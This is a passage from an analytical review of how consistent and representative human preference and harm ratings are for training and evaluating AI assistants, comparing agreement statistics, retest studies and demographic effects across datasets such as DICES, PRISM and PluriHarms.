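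Ghafouri and colleagues also answer several objections from the standard view. The first is that statisticians can already handle inconsistent raters, for example by adding parameters for each person to the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers reply that no formula can recover a preference the rater never had, and that a badly worded question needs rewriting. The second is that inconsistencies average out, but in their data, inconsistent raters tended to judge requests as less harmful, so including them shifted the average in that direction. The third is that these raters weren't paying attention, but the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. The researchers acknowledge that it is unknown whether removing or downweighting such ratings would produce a better assistant.

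### Which views can be true together

The stand-in and standard views are partly compatible. Human ratings may be the best measure available for answers that haven't been optimized, and still become a bad one after heavy optimization for high scores, as some of the learned metrics did. InstructGPT's gains in accuracy also fit both views, because early training may improve quality while later training exploits the raters. The views differ on how soon ratings become a bad measure, and on whether collecting fresh ratings can keep delaying it.

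The standard view conflicts more directly with the other three over whether errors are random. Accidental votes for the wrong model cancel out. But if voters consistently miss factual errors in fluent answers, additional votes keep favoring the more fluent model. A majority vote can also pick a different winner from an average score. Casper and colleagues imagine one kind of answer that raters always score 1, and another that they score 10 in the 40% of cases where they recognize its value and 0 in the rest. The second kind has the higher average score, 4, but it loses 60% of comparisons, and collecting more of them only makes that result more certain.

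The pluralist and measurement views fit together well, since researchers would first remove responses that reflect no preference and then represent the differences that remain. But the views make different predictions about a given disagreement, and researchers can test them by asking raters the same question again. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same scores whether 60% of raters firmly prefer answer A or everyone is almost indifferent and picks A six times in ten. In the first case nearly everyone will make the same choice a month later, and in the second only 52% will (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). Only the first result calls for an assistant that can serve two groups, because in the second all the raters have the same weak preference.

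Casper and colleagues belong partly with the pluralists, since they also argue that a single reward can't represent a diverse society and that the majority wins when preferences differ. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* combines the two views more closely. It accepts that better ways of combining preferences are necessary, but argues that they will achieve little if the assistant simply agrees with each user.

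The table lists each view's predictions on five questions. Proponents addressed only some of these questions directly, so we inferred several predictions from their arguments.

| Question | Stand-in view | Standard view | Pluralist view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do raters agree? | Often, including when they all miss the same fault | Moderately, and more ratings make up for the rest | Less where people want different things, however careful they are | Less on value questions, where individuals also contradict themselves |
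| Does the rater pool matter? | Somewhat, since experts are harder to fool but not immune | Little, if raters are careful and resemble users | A great deal, because each pool has its own majority | Yes, partly because groups read the same question differently |
| What happens when models train on ratings? | Ratings keep rising after quality has stopped improving | Quality rises with ratings, given fresh data and a penalty for drift | Majority tastes crowd out the others | Models learn the effects of wording and layout as if they were values |
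| Can ratings separate the top models? | Less and less, as style decides more comparisons | Yes, with enough votes | Only for particular groups and uses, with no single best model | Only where raters have a real preference, however many vote |
| Do highly rated answers help the user? | Not reliably, and least where users can't check them | Usually | Mostly users who share the majority's tastes | Unknown until someone compares ratings with outcomes |

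## How far raters agree about helpfulness

When two people compare the same pair of assistant answers, they usually pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All four views can explain this level of agreement, so we can't tell from the percentage alone which is right.

### The reported figures

In two early OpenAI studies, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their raters preferred the same summary as the researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues measured how often InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The screening may have raised agreement, but a second group of raters who hadn't taken the test agreed with each other slightly more than the screened group did.

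For the early data described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic judged crowdworkers mainly by the quality of their conversations with the assistant and didn't filter them by agreement. It later compared their choices with its researchers' and called the agreement poor compared with OpenAI's. In 2023, Meta had three people judge each comparison between its Llama 2 models and their rivals. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately.

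Recent studies cover more kinds of work. For *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared finished documents and other work from their own occupations, spending over an hour on each comparison. *TaP* (2025) collected judgements on answers to 300 prompts. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked long AI-written reports on computer science questions. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studied emotional conversations.

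Nvidia has released several large collections of ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) contains scores for single answers, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 and another collection, MultiPref, as they stood before disagreements were removed.

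| Study | Raters | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Hired raters against researchers | Choose the better summary | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers against each other | Choose the better summary | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Screened contractors | Rank answers | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Contractors without screening | Rank answers | 77% |
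| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworkers against researchers | Choose the better answer | About 63% |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Three raters per comparison | Compare on a seven-point scale | Gwet's AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers | Choose the more helpful answer | 69% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four raters per pair | Compare, with ties | Weighted kappa of 0.27 |
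| *HelpSteer2* | Crowdworkers | Score one answer for helpfulness | Weighted kappa of 0.47, or 0.71 after filtering |
| Wang and colleagues | Crowdworkers and specialists | Compare on a six-point scale | Weighted kappa of 0.89 after filtering |
| *TaP* | Annotators | Compare, with ties | Almost 80% |
| *GDPval* | Professionals in the occupation | Compare pieces of work | 71% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Five experts | Rank three reports, with ties | 55% |
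| Lubrano and colleagues | Three raters | Compare replies in emotional conversations | 58% (kappa from −0.02 to 0.23) |

The agreement rates for simple choices between two answers are roughly comparable and show no clear trend. The professionals in GDPval agreed about as often as OpenAI's raters had several years earlier, even though they were experts and took much longer. Anthropic's 63% is a little different because it measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, so it also reflects any difference in what the two groups wanted.

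Allowing ties makes the percentages harder to compare. The 55% from Hwang and colleagues is the lowest in the table, but their experts could also call two reports equally good. If the experts had used all three verdicts equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and 55% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.33. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement would be 50%, and the kappa would be 0.10.

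Kappa generally can't be calculated from percentage agreement without knowing how often the raters gave each verdict. In an extreme example from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time on one check of the study's test material, but kappa was −0.010. Both had given almost every item the same verdict, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%.

The kappas in the table aren't comparable with each other either. Llama 2's AC2 is similar to kappa but corrects for chance differently. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones, so two raters who each slightly prefer a different answer lower it only a little.

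Filtering affects reported agreement even more. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. If five raters chose between two options at random, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three most similar ratings would produce perfect agreement. The six-point scale weakens this effect, and the raters were certainly not choosing at random, but 0.89 mostly describes the ratings that were kept. For HelpSteer2, filtering removed about half of all annotations. This may well improve the training data, since some of the rejected ratings were careless, but it also removes ratings from people who had good reasons to disagree.

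A third kind of statistic describes the average of several raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's scores for 300 answers had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, and the study reports a reliability of 0.996 for their combined score. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

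where *r* is the reliability of a single rater. With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.967 this gives 0.996. But nine raters with an *r* of only 0.5 would still reach 0.90. The 0.969 that Ji and colleagues found between two runs of chatbot ratings was also a correlation between averages, so it doesn't conflict with individual raters disagreeing quite often.

Agreement also depends on which answers are compared, so a study can report higher agreement by including some bad ones. Hwang and colleagues list agreement of 68% to 84% in similar studies of research reports, and found that experts agreed less when the systems were close in quality. Meta reported the same pattern for Llama 2, where AC2 was near the bottom of the range when the two models won about equally often and near the top when one was clearly better.

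The wording of the question can also lower agreement. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed on 69% of pairs when asked which answer was more helpful and on 67% when asked which was safer, but on only 62% when they had to combine the two into one judgement. Some of them probably gave safety more weight than others. A developer can partly avoid this disagreement about priorities by asking two questions, but someone still has to decide how to combine the results.

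### What 70% agreement implies

Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability *q*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If agreement is 70%, solving for *q* gives

*q* = (1 + √(2 × 0.70 − 1)) / 2 = 0.82

A majority of three raters is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*) = 0.54 + 0.37 = 0.91

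If raters agree on 70% of pairs, a majority vote of five would be right 95% of the time. Even at 55% agreement, each rater would be right 66% of the time, and a vote of 17 would be as accurate as a vote of three at 70% agreement. This supports the standard view's reliance on large numbers, as long as the raters' mistakes are independent.

However, the equation for *q* has a second solution, 0.18. Raters who picked the worse answer 82% of the time would agree with each other as often as raters who picked the better answer that often. So agreement could stay at 70% across a dataset even if most raters picked the worse answer on some pairs.

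In a hypothetical set of answer pairs, 20% are pairs where one answer contains a serious error but reads better, and raters choose that answer 82% of the time. In the other 80%, they choose the better answer 82% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right.

| Number of raters | No shared bias | Shared bias on 20% of pairs | The biased pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 69% | 18% |
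| 3 | 91% | 75% | 9% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 5% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Additional raters still improve accuracy overall, but it can't rise above 80%. On the biased pairs they lower it, because voting overrides the few correct individual choices. A developer who looked only at agreement would see 70% in both cases. The 20% share of biased pairs is invented, and the real share presumably depends on how well raters can check the answers.

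Majority voting can also make data look more reliable without making it more accurate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels for texts with individual people's labels and with their majority vote. Using the vote raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average. According to the paper, this doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because the vote may have overridden a reasonable minority reading.

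Agreement would also be 70% if nobody made mistakes and 82% of people firmly preferred one answer in each pair. The only way to distinguish this case from random error is to ask the same people again.

### One person's scores for similar items

Few public datasets contain repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to search for repeats. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, they found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They chose 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of the changes in people's scores.

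The pairs were less similar than this suggests. The user's message was identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the assistant's reply was identical in only 65. In most of the rest, the rater was scoring a different reply and may have had good reason to change the score. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. That larger set probably includes many different replies to the same message, which people should score differently. Neither count shows how often raters scored identical replies inconsistently, which is what we most want to know.

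The scores differed by an average of 35 points in the 44 inconsistent pairs where the message, reply and model were all the same. The researchers classified 25 of these pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes include the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100, and an accurate answer, scored 89 and 15, about whether people can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt). The researchers counted the scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference, because a reader could reasonably find the reply either balanced or evasive. In one of the artifacts, the assistant had only repeated the user's message, and the rater scored it 47 one time and 1 the other.

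These examples show that some raters give nearly meaningless scores, but not how common this is, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes, but one of their criteria was whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They acknowledge that they couldn't observe what the raters were thinking and that other people might classify borderline cases differently.

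Their other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. They judged that three made the same request in different words. On those three, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

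That rater probably did react to the wording. The evidence is weaker for the three pairs as a whole, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may have seen differences that the researcher considered unimportant. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, yet raters scored the milder one at least 15 points higher in 8% of cases. That is harder to explain as a sensible reaction to the text.

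The most striking claim concerns majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency in another way. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's scores

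A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, dividing scores at 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11.

Removing inconsistent raters probably flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%, rather than the reported 18.6%. The reported figure seems to come from adding both sets of flips, since 28 of 150 is about 18.7%. Some of the 17 flips would likely have happened with any smaller pool of raters, because PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts.

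The measure is also questionable, because the prompts within a theme range from harmless to clearly dangerous, and a careful rater should score them differently. Someone who scored every prompt about self-harm at 90 would look very consistent. The more consistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, which might mean that they had firmer standards or that they distinguished less between mild and serious requests. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use a questionnaire to screen out inconsistent raters.

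### Why raters split, and what reward models learn

Zhang and colleagues think most disagreements about helpfulness come from differences in what people want. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

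They read 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each collection to find the causes. The table gives the share of these disagreements that each cause affected. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
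| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One answer refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| What the assistant is able to do | 4% | 4% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In another example, the user tells the assistant to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes what such a server does, and the other starts behaving like one. Both readings of the request are reasonable, and a rater has to guess which one the user meant.

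These causes fit the pluralist view well. The researchers conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as style or an unclear request, and that rater error is not the main reason. But their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A great many pairs of answers differ in length, so a reader looking for a cause of disagreement will often find one there. The researchers' agreement on the causes was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Nobody asked the raters to judge the pairs again, so we don't know whether someone who chose the short answer about necklaces always prefers short answers or was in a hurry that day.

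If the differences are real, a reward model should give similar scores to two answers that split raters, or at least treat its preference as uncertain. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both collections and also tested two larger published models. They used AUROC to measure how well a small gap between two scores predicted that people had disagreed. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair on which people disagreed has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

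The standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The rewards they assigned were not useful for detecting disagreement between raters, even when the researchers trained the models on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice. An assistant trained with such a model would get about as much reward for satisfying one side of a split as for an answer that everyone preferred.

The researchers then trained a model to predict an average score and a spread for each answer. It predicted people's choices about as well as before, at 66% on MultiPref, and its AUROC for detecting disagreement rose to 0.62. A model that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. So the disagreements are partly predictable from the text, which suggests they aren't pure noise. But unclear requests and close calls might be predictable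 too, and an AUROC of 0.65 is too low to flag disagreements reliably.

Language models used as judges also had trouble recognizing when people disagreed. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. When a request was unclear, judges gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several meanings and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A developer who relies on such a judge would discourage clarifying questions, even though many users might prefer them.

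### Clear and close comparisons

Defenders of the standard view can reasonably reply that it hardly matters if raters are inconsistent about greetings or split over the length of an answer about necklaces. People should recognize when one answer is clearly better, as even Ghafouri and colleagues accept, and those are the cases training mostly needs to get right. The Llama 2 results are consistent with this.

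*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a more direct test. Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, so they were judging help they had wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again between them, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. This was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

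The direction of the gap supports the standard view, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance with so few comparisons. Surprisingly, people repeated only three in four of their strong preferences after three days. The researchers counted only a repeated preference for the same answer as agreement, so some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

If 68% is typical, a large part of the apparent disagreement between raters might be each person's own inconsistency. By the earlier formula, someone who repeats 68% of their choices picks their usual favourite about 80% of the time. Two such people with identical tastes would also agree on only 68% of pairs, which is close to several of the figures for different raters in the table. This is tentative, because the figures come from different tasks and the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest is tiny.

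Larger studies have found that people answer difficult questions less consistently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) analysed repeated moral choices by 404 people over at least three sessions each, and found that their choices were less stable for the scenarios they found harder. Choices also tended to be slightly less stable when people took longer to decide, so haste probably doesn't fully explain the instability. If ratings of assistants work in the same way, they will become less consistent as models improve, because it is harder to choose between two good answers than between a good one and a bad one.

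Settling the matter would take a study in which several people judge the same pairs of answers and each judges them again after a few weeks. The pairs should include both clear and close comparisons, and the researchers should measure two rates:

- *b*, how often two different people choose the same answer
- *t*, how often one person chooses the same answer twice

For any one pair, let *p* be a person's chance of choosing the first answer. If a person's two choices are independent, then averaging over people gives

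*t* − *b* = 2 × (variance of *p* between people)

If *b* is 70% and *t* is 72%, the variance is 0.01. People then have nearly the same preferences but apply them inconsistently, so more ratings will help, as the standard view predicts. If *t* is instead 95%, the variance is 0.125 and people have firm preferences that differ, as the pluralists argue. The measurement view predicts that *t* will fall towards 50% on questions about values, even among attentive raters. Remembering an earlier choice would inflate *t*, which is a reason to wait longer than three days before asking again.

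Some of the necessary data already exists. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a public collection with 2,582 prompts that each have ratings from at least 10 people. A researcher could estimate *b* from it and ask some of the same people to return. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

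Such a study would do little to test the stand-in view, because *t* and *b* could both be high even if raters favoured the wrong answer.

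## How far harmlessness ratings depend on who rates

A rater judging helpfulness can usually imagine being the user, but harm often falls on other people, such as the target of a scam or the members of a group that an answer insults. Raters who belong to that group may notice things that others miss. The pluralist view therefore predicts that harmlessness ratings depend heavily on the rater pool, while the standard view predicts that careful raters with clear instructions will mostly agree. In the studies so far, a rater's demographic group is a poor predictor of their ratings in general, but it can determine how particular conversations are rated.

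### How raters judge harm

To collect ratings for training, developers often ask raters which of two answers is less harmful. As with helpfulness ratings, comparing answers avoids the problem that some raters score everything more strictly than others, but raters still disagree about which harms matter most.

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) measured how harmful models' answers were under red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. At the data company Appen, 26 experienced red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of which included images, to draw out illegal, unethical or misleading content. The researchers sent every prompt to four models. Another 17 trained raters then scored the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written them.

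A refusal normally gets the best possible score on a harmlessness scale. Raters judge only harm, and "I can't help with that" contains none, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly harmless. Van Doren and Ford point out that refusing prevents harm in practice. They recommend reporting how often a model refuses alongside how harmful its other responses are.

The difference can be large. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026) sent the same prompts to newer models from the same companies and had 12 raters score the answers. The raters marked flat refusals separately, so we can compare two OpenAI models with and without those refusals.

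| Share of ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 63% | 0.4% |
| At least mildly harmful | 19% | 27% |
| At least mildly harmful, leaving out flat refusals | 52% | 27% |
| Very or extremely harmful | 9% | 5% |

By the usual measure, GPT-5 was more harmful than GPT-4o. If we exclude refusals, GPT-5 looks much less harmful, but this is unfair to GPT-4o, which probably refused the most blatant requests and gets no credit for correctly doing so. GPT-5 gave more answers that were mildly harmful but fewer that were seriously harmful. Which model is safer depends on how we weigh mild harm against serious harm, and on whether we mind refusals.

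Both papers attribute the low harm scores of Anthropic's Claude models largely to frequent refusals. The counts in the second paper don't support this, since raters marked a flat refusal in only 13% of their ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5, far fewer than for GPT-4o.

### Datasets with many raters

Most projects collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare groups of raters. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnic group, and later removed 19 people for careless work. For another 990 conversations, they collected 60 to 70 ratings per conversation from people in India and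 the US.

Raters answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, on topics such as dangerous advice, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall rating was "unsafe". About 33% of ratings were unsafe, 60% safe and the rest unsure. Under this rule, adding questions can only raise the share of unsafe ratings, so the 33% isn't comparable with results from a shorter form.

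Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited a much broader pool of 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first described their background and values. The researchers then asked each of them to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Participants scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what a good reply was. The slider measures overall quality, so harm is only one thing that could lower a score.

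Participants in the survey largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on whether it should reflect their own values, which received an average rating of 54 with a standard deviation of 26. Their stated priorities were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply.

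PRISM is less suited to comparing groups because participants wrote their own messages. If one group gives lower scores, its members may have stricter standards, or they may have raised topics that the models handle badly. Kirk and colleagues found some differences in which topics groups chose, although people of many backgrounds raised each topic.

PluriHarms avoids this problem by giving all 100 of its raters the same 150 requests. To get borderline cases, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected mainly from the middle of that range. The raters, all in the US, scored how harmful each request was from 0 to 100. The researchers gave them a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100, and told them to use their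 own values in between. The raters never saw an assistant's reply, so their scores measure how harmful people think a request is. They don't measure how harmful the reply would be, since an assistant can answer a dangerous request harmlessly.

### Differences between groups and between individuals

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed the DICES ratings with a statistical model that separates several sources of variation. In simplified form,

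tendency to answer "unsafe" = rater's strictness + conversation's harmfulness + demographic effects + noise

Excluding demographic effects, their estimates imply that about 32% of the variation came from differences between conversations and 28% from differences in how strict the raters were. The remaining 40% includes cases where a particular person reacted unusually to a particular conversation.

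Most of the difference in strictness was between individuals in the same demographic group. When the researchers accounted for race, gender, age, education and their combinations, the unexplained variance in strictness fell only from 0.72 to 0.66. In a simpler model without the combinations, it rose to 0.81, probably because the demographic analyses had to leave out people who hadn't reported their race. The paper also reports that demographics and the phase of data collection together explain 28% to 30% of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

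Some groups did differ on average. Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters, and East Asian women were less likely. But the model has no term for country, so the result for South Asian raters may partly reflect differences between India and the US. Homan and colleagues also estimate that Indigenous raters reacted more strongly to severe content, but only 10 raters were Indigenous.

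PluriHarms similarly found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the request, such as whether it involved child abuse or self-harm, explained 27%. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues argue that the 2.3% reflects a real pattern, because most of the variation is between requests, which raters' traits can't explain. Even so, the traits are of little use for predicting scores. If scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, knowing someone's traits would reduce the typical error from 30 points to 29.7.

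The large differences between individual raters support the pluralist view less than they might seem to. Some of the variation comes from raters' inconsistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they compared scores for similar requests. Differences in strictness among DICES raters are more stable, holding across hundreds of conversations, but they would mostly cancel out in a pairwise comparison.

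Averages can also hide strong disagreement about particular items. In one DICES conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when they got back. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters called this unsafe. They suggest, plausibly, that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. But they chose this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, a few of the 350 conversations would show a gap that large by chance.

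### How a minority loses every vote

Most projects combine their ratings into one verdict by majority vote. Suppose 20% of a rater pool belongs to a group that recognises a coded insult, and nobody else does. If each panel mirrors the pool, the group loses by 4 votes to 1 on a panel of five and by 8,000 to 2,000 on a panel of ten thousand, so adding raters doesn't change the verdict.

When the project draws panels at random, the group has a majority on about 10% of panels of three, 6% of panels of five and 1% of panels of eleven. So adding raters, the standard remedy for noisy ratings, makes the project more likely to record the insult as harmless. Averaging the scores doesn't help much either. If the group gives the answer a harm score of 90 and everyone else gives it 10, the average is 26.

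A different mix of raters could have changed the majority verdict on the lynching conversation from unsafe to safe. DICES had nearly equal numbers of Black and White raters, and 52% of the two groups combined called the conversation unsafe. If Black raters had made up 20% of this combined pool, and the share calling it unsafe within each group had stayed the same, the figure would have been 43%.

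A project could count each group's ratings separately and flag an answer if a majority of any group objects, but this requires many more raters. Suppose 40% of people in every group object to an answer, and the project asks 20 people from each of five groups. At least one group will have a majority against the answer about half the time, just by chance. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting from many groups and, if money is short, having each person rate fewer items so that each item gets more raters. This can reveal that a group disagrees, but someone still has to decide what to do about the disagreement.

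### Crowdworkers, experts and users

In-house safety specialists, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled the same 350 DICES conversations, and five of them checked each label. Their verdict differed from the raters' majority in 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

Random carelessness can't explain this, because it would mostly cancel out among about a hundred raters. The experts may have noticed real dangers that other people missed, or they may have known the company's rules better. For instance, DICES counts promoting a brand as a violation, which few people would consider unsafe. The experts' labels therefore show what trained staff think the policy requires, which is not necessarily the right answer about harm. In some of these conversations, a minority of the raters may also have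 seen the same problem as the experts but been outvoted.

None of these studies recruited a product's own users, although PRISM comes fairly close because its participants judged replies to their own messages. Users know what they meant by a request and whether an answer upset them. But someone who wants help with a fraud won't mark down an answer that provides it, and the victim never rates the answer. Volunteers can also be unreliable, and the organisers of ConvAI2 had to discard their volunteers' ratings.

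A newer problem is that paid raters may ask a language model to do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 survey in which 34% of people on Prolific said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Neither figure is about harm ratings. Raters have less reason to automate moving a slider, because it is so quick, but they may be more tempted when they have to explain their choice or read a long answer.

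If raters do use models, the data may look better than before. Suppose 34% of raters in every group copied their verdicts from the same model. About 12% of rater pairs would agree automatically because both had copied. A 34-point gap between two groups would shrink to about 22 points, and an analyst might conclude that the groups had similar values. Checking for suspiciously fast work, as the DICES researchers did, might not catch this, because using a chatbot also takes time.

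### Agreement when harm is rare

Researchers often use agreement statistics such as kappa and alpha to decide whether harm ratings are good enough. But these statistics correct for chance agreement, so when few answers are harmful, even a few disagreements lower them a lot.

Gwet's AC2, which Meta used for Llama 2, is less sensitive to this. In its simplest form, with only two verdicts and no weights, it is

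AC = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), with *p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and π is the overall share of answers that raters flag as harmful. This looks like kappa, but the chance term behaves in the opposite way. As harm becomes rare, kappa's chance term rises towards 1, while this one falls towards 0.

Suppose every rater flags 90% of harmful answers and mistakenly flags 5% of harmless ones. The same raters judge two models, one that gives harmful answers 50% of the time and one that gives them 2% of the time.

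| | Half of answers harmful | 2% of answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | 86% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| AC | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| If one rater flags an answer, a second does too | 86% | 28% |

The raters are equally skilled in both cases, so the kappa of 0.23 doesn't mean they did worse on the safer model. The AC of 0.89 is high because raters agree about the many harmless answers, but it overstates their agreement about harmful ones, since a second rater confirms only 28% of flags. A developer who wants to find the rare harmful answers needs that 28% figure, which neither kappa nor AC gives.

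Van Doren and Ford reported an alpha of 0.818 for ratings of GPT-4o's answers and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's, with the same raters, scale and prompts. In the follow-up, Ford and colleagues added AC2 and the percentage of exact agreement. The table shows six of the eight models in that paper.

| Model | Not at all harmful | Of which flat refusals | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
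| GPT-4o | 81% | 63% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 40% | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 2% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 1% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 13% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 0.4% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

(The refusal figures are shares of all ratings.)

The Claude models have low alphas and very high AC2s, as we would expect when harm is rare and most disagreements are small. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because raters called 81% of answers harmless for both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

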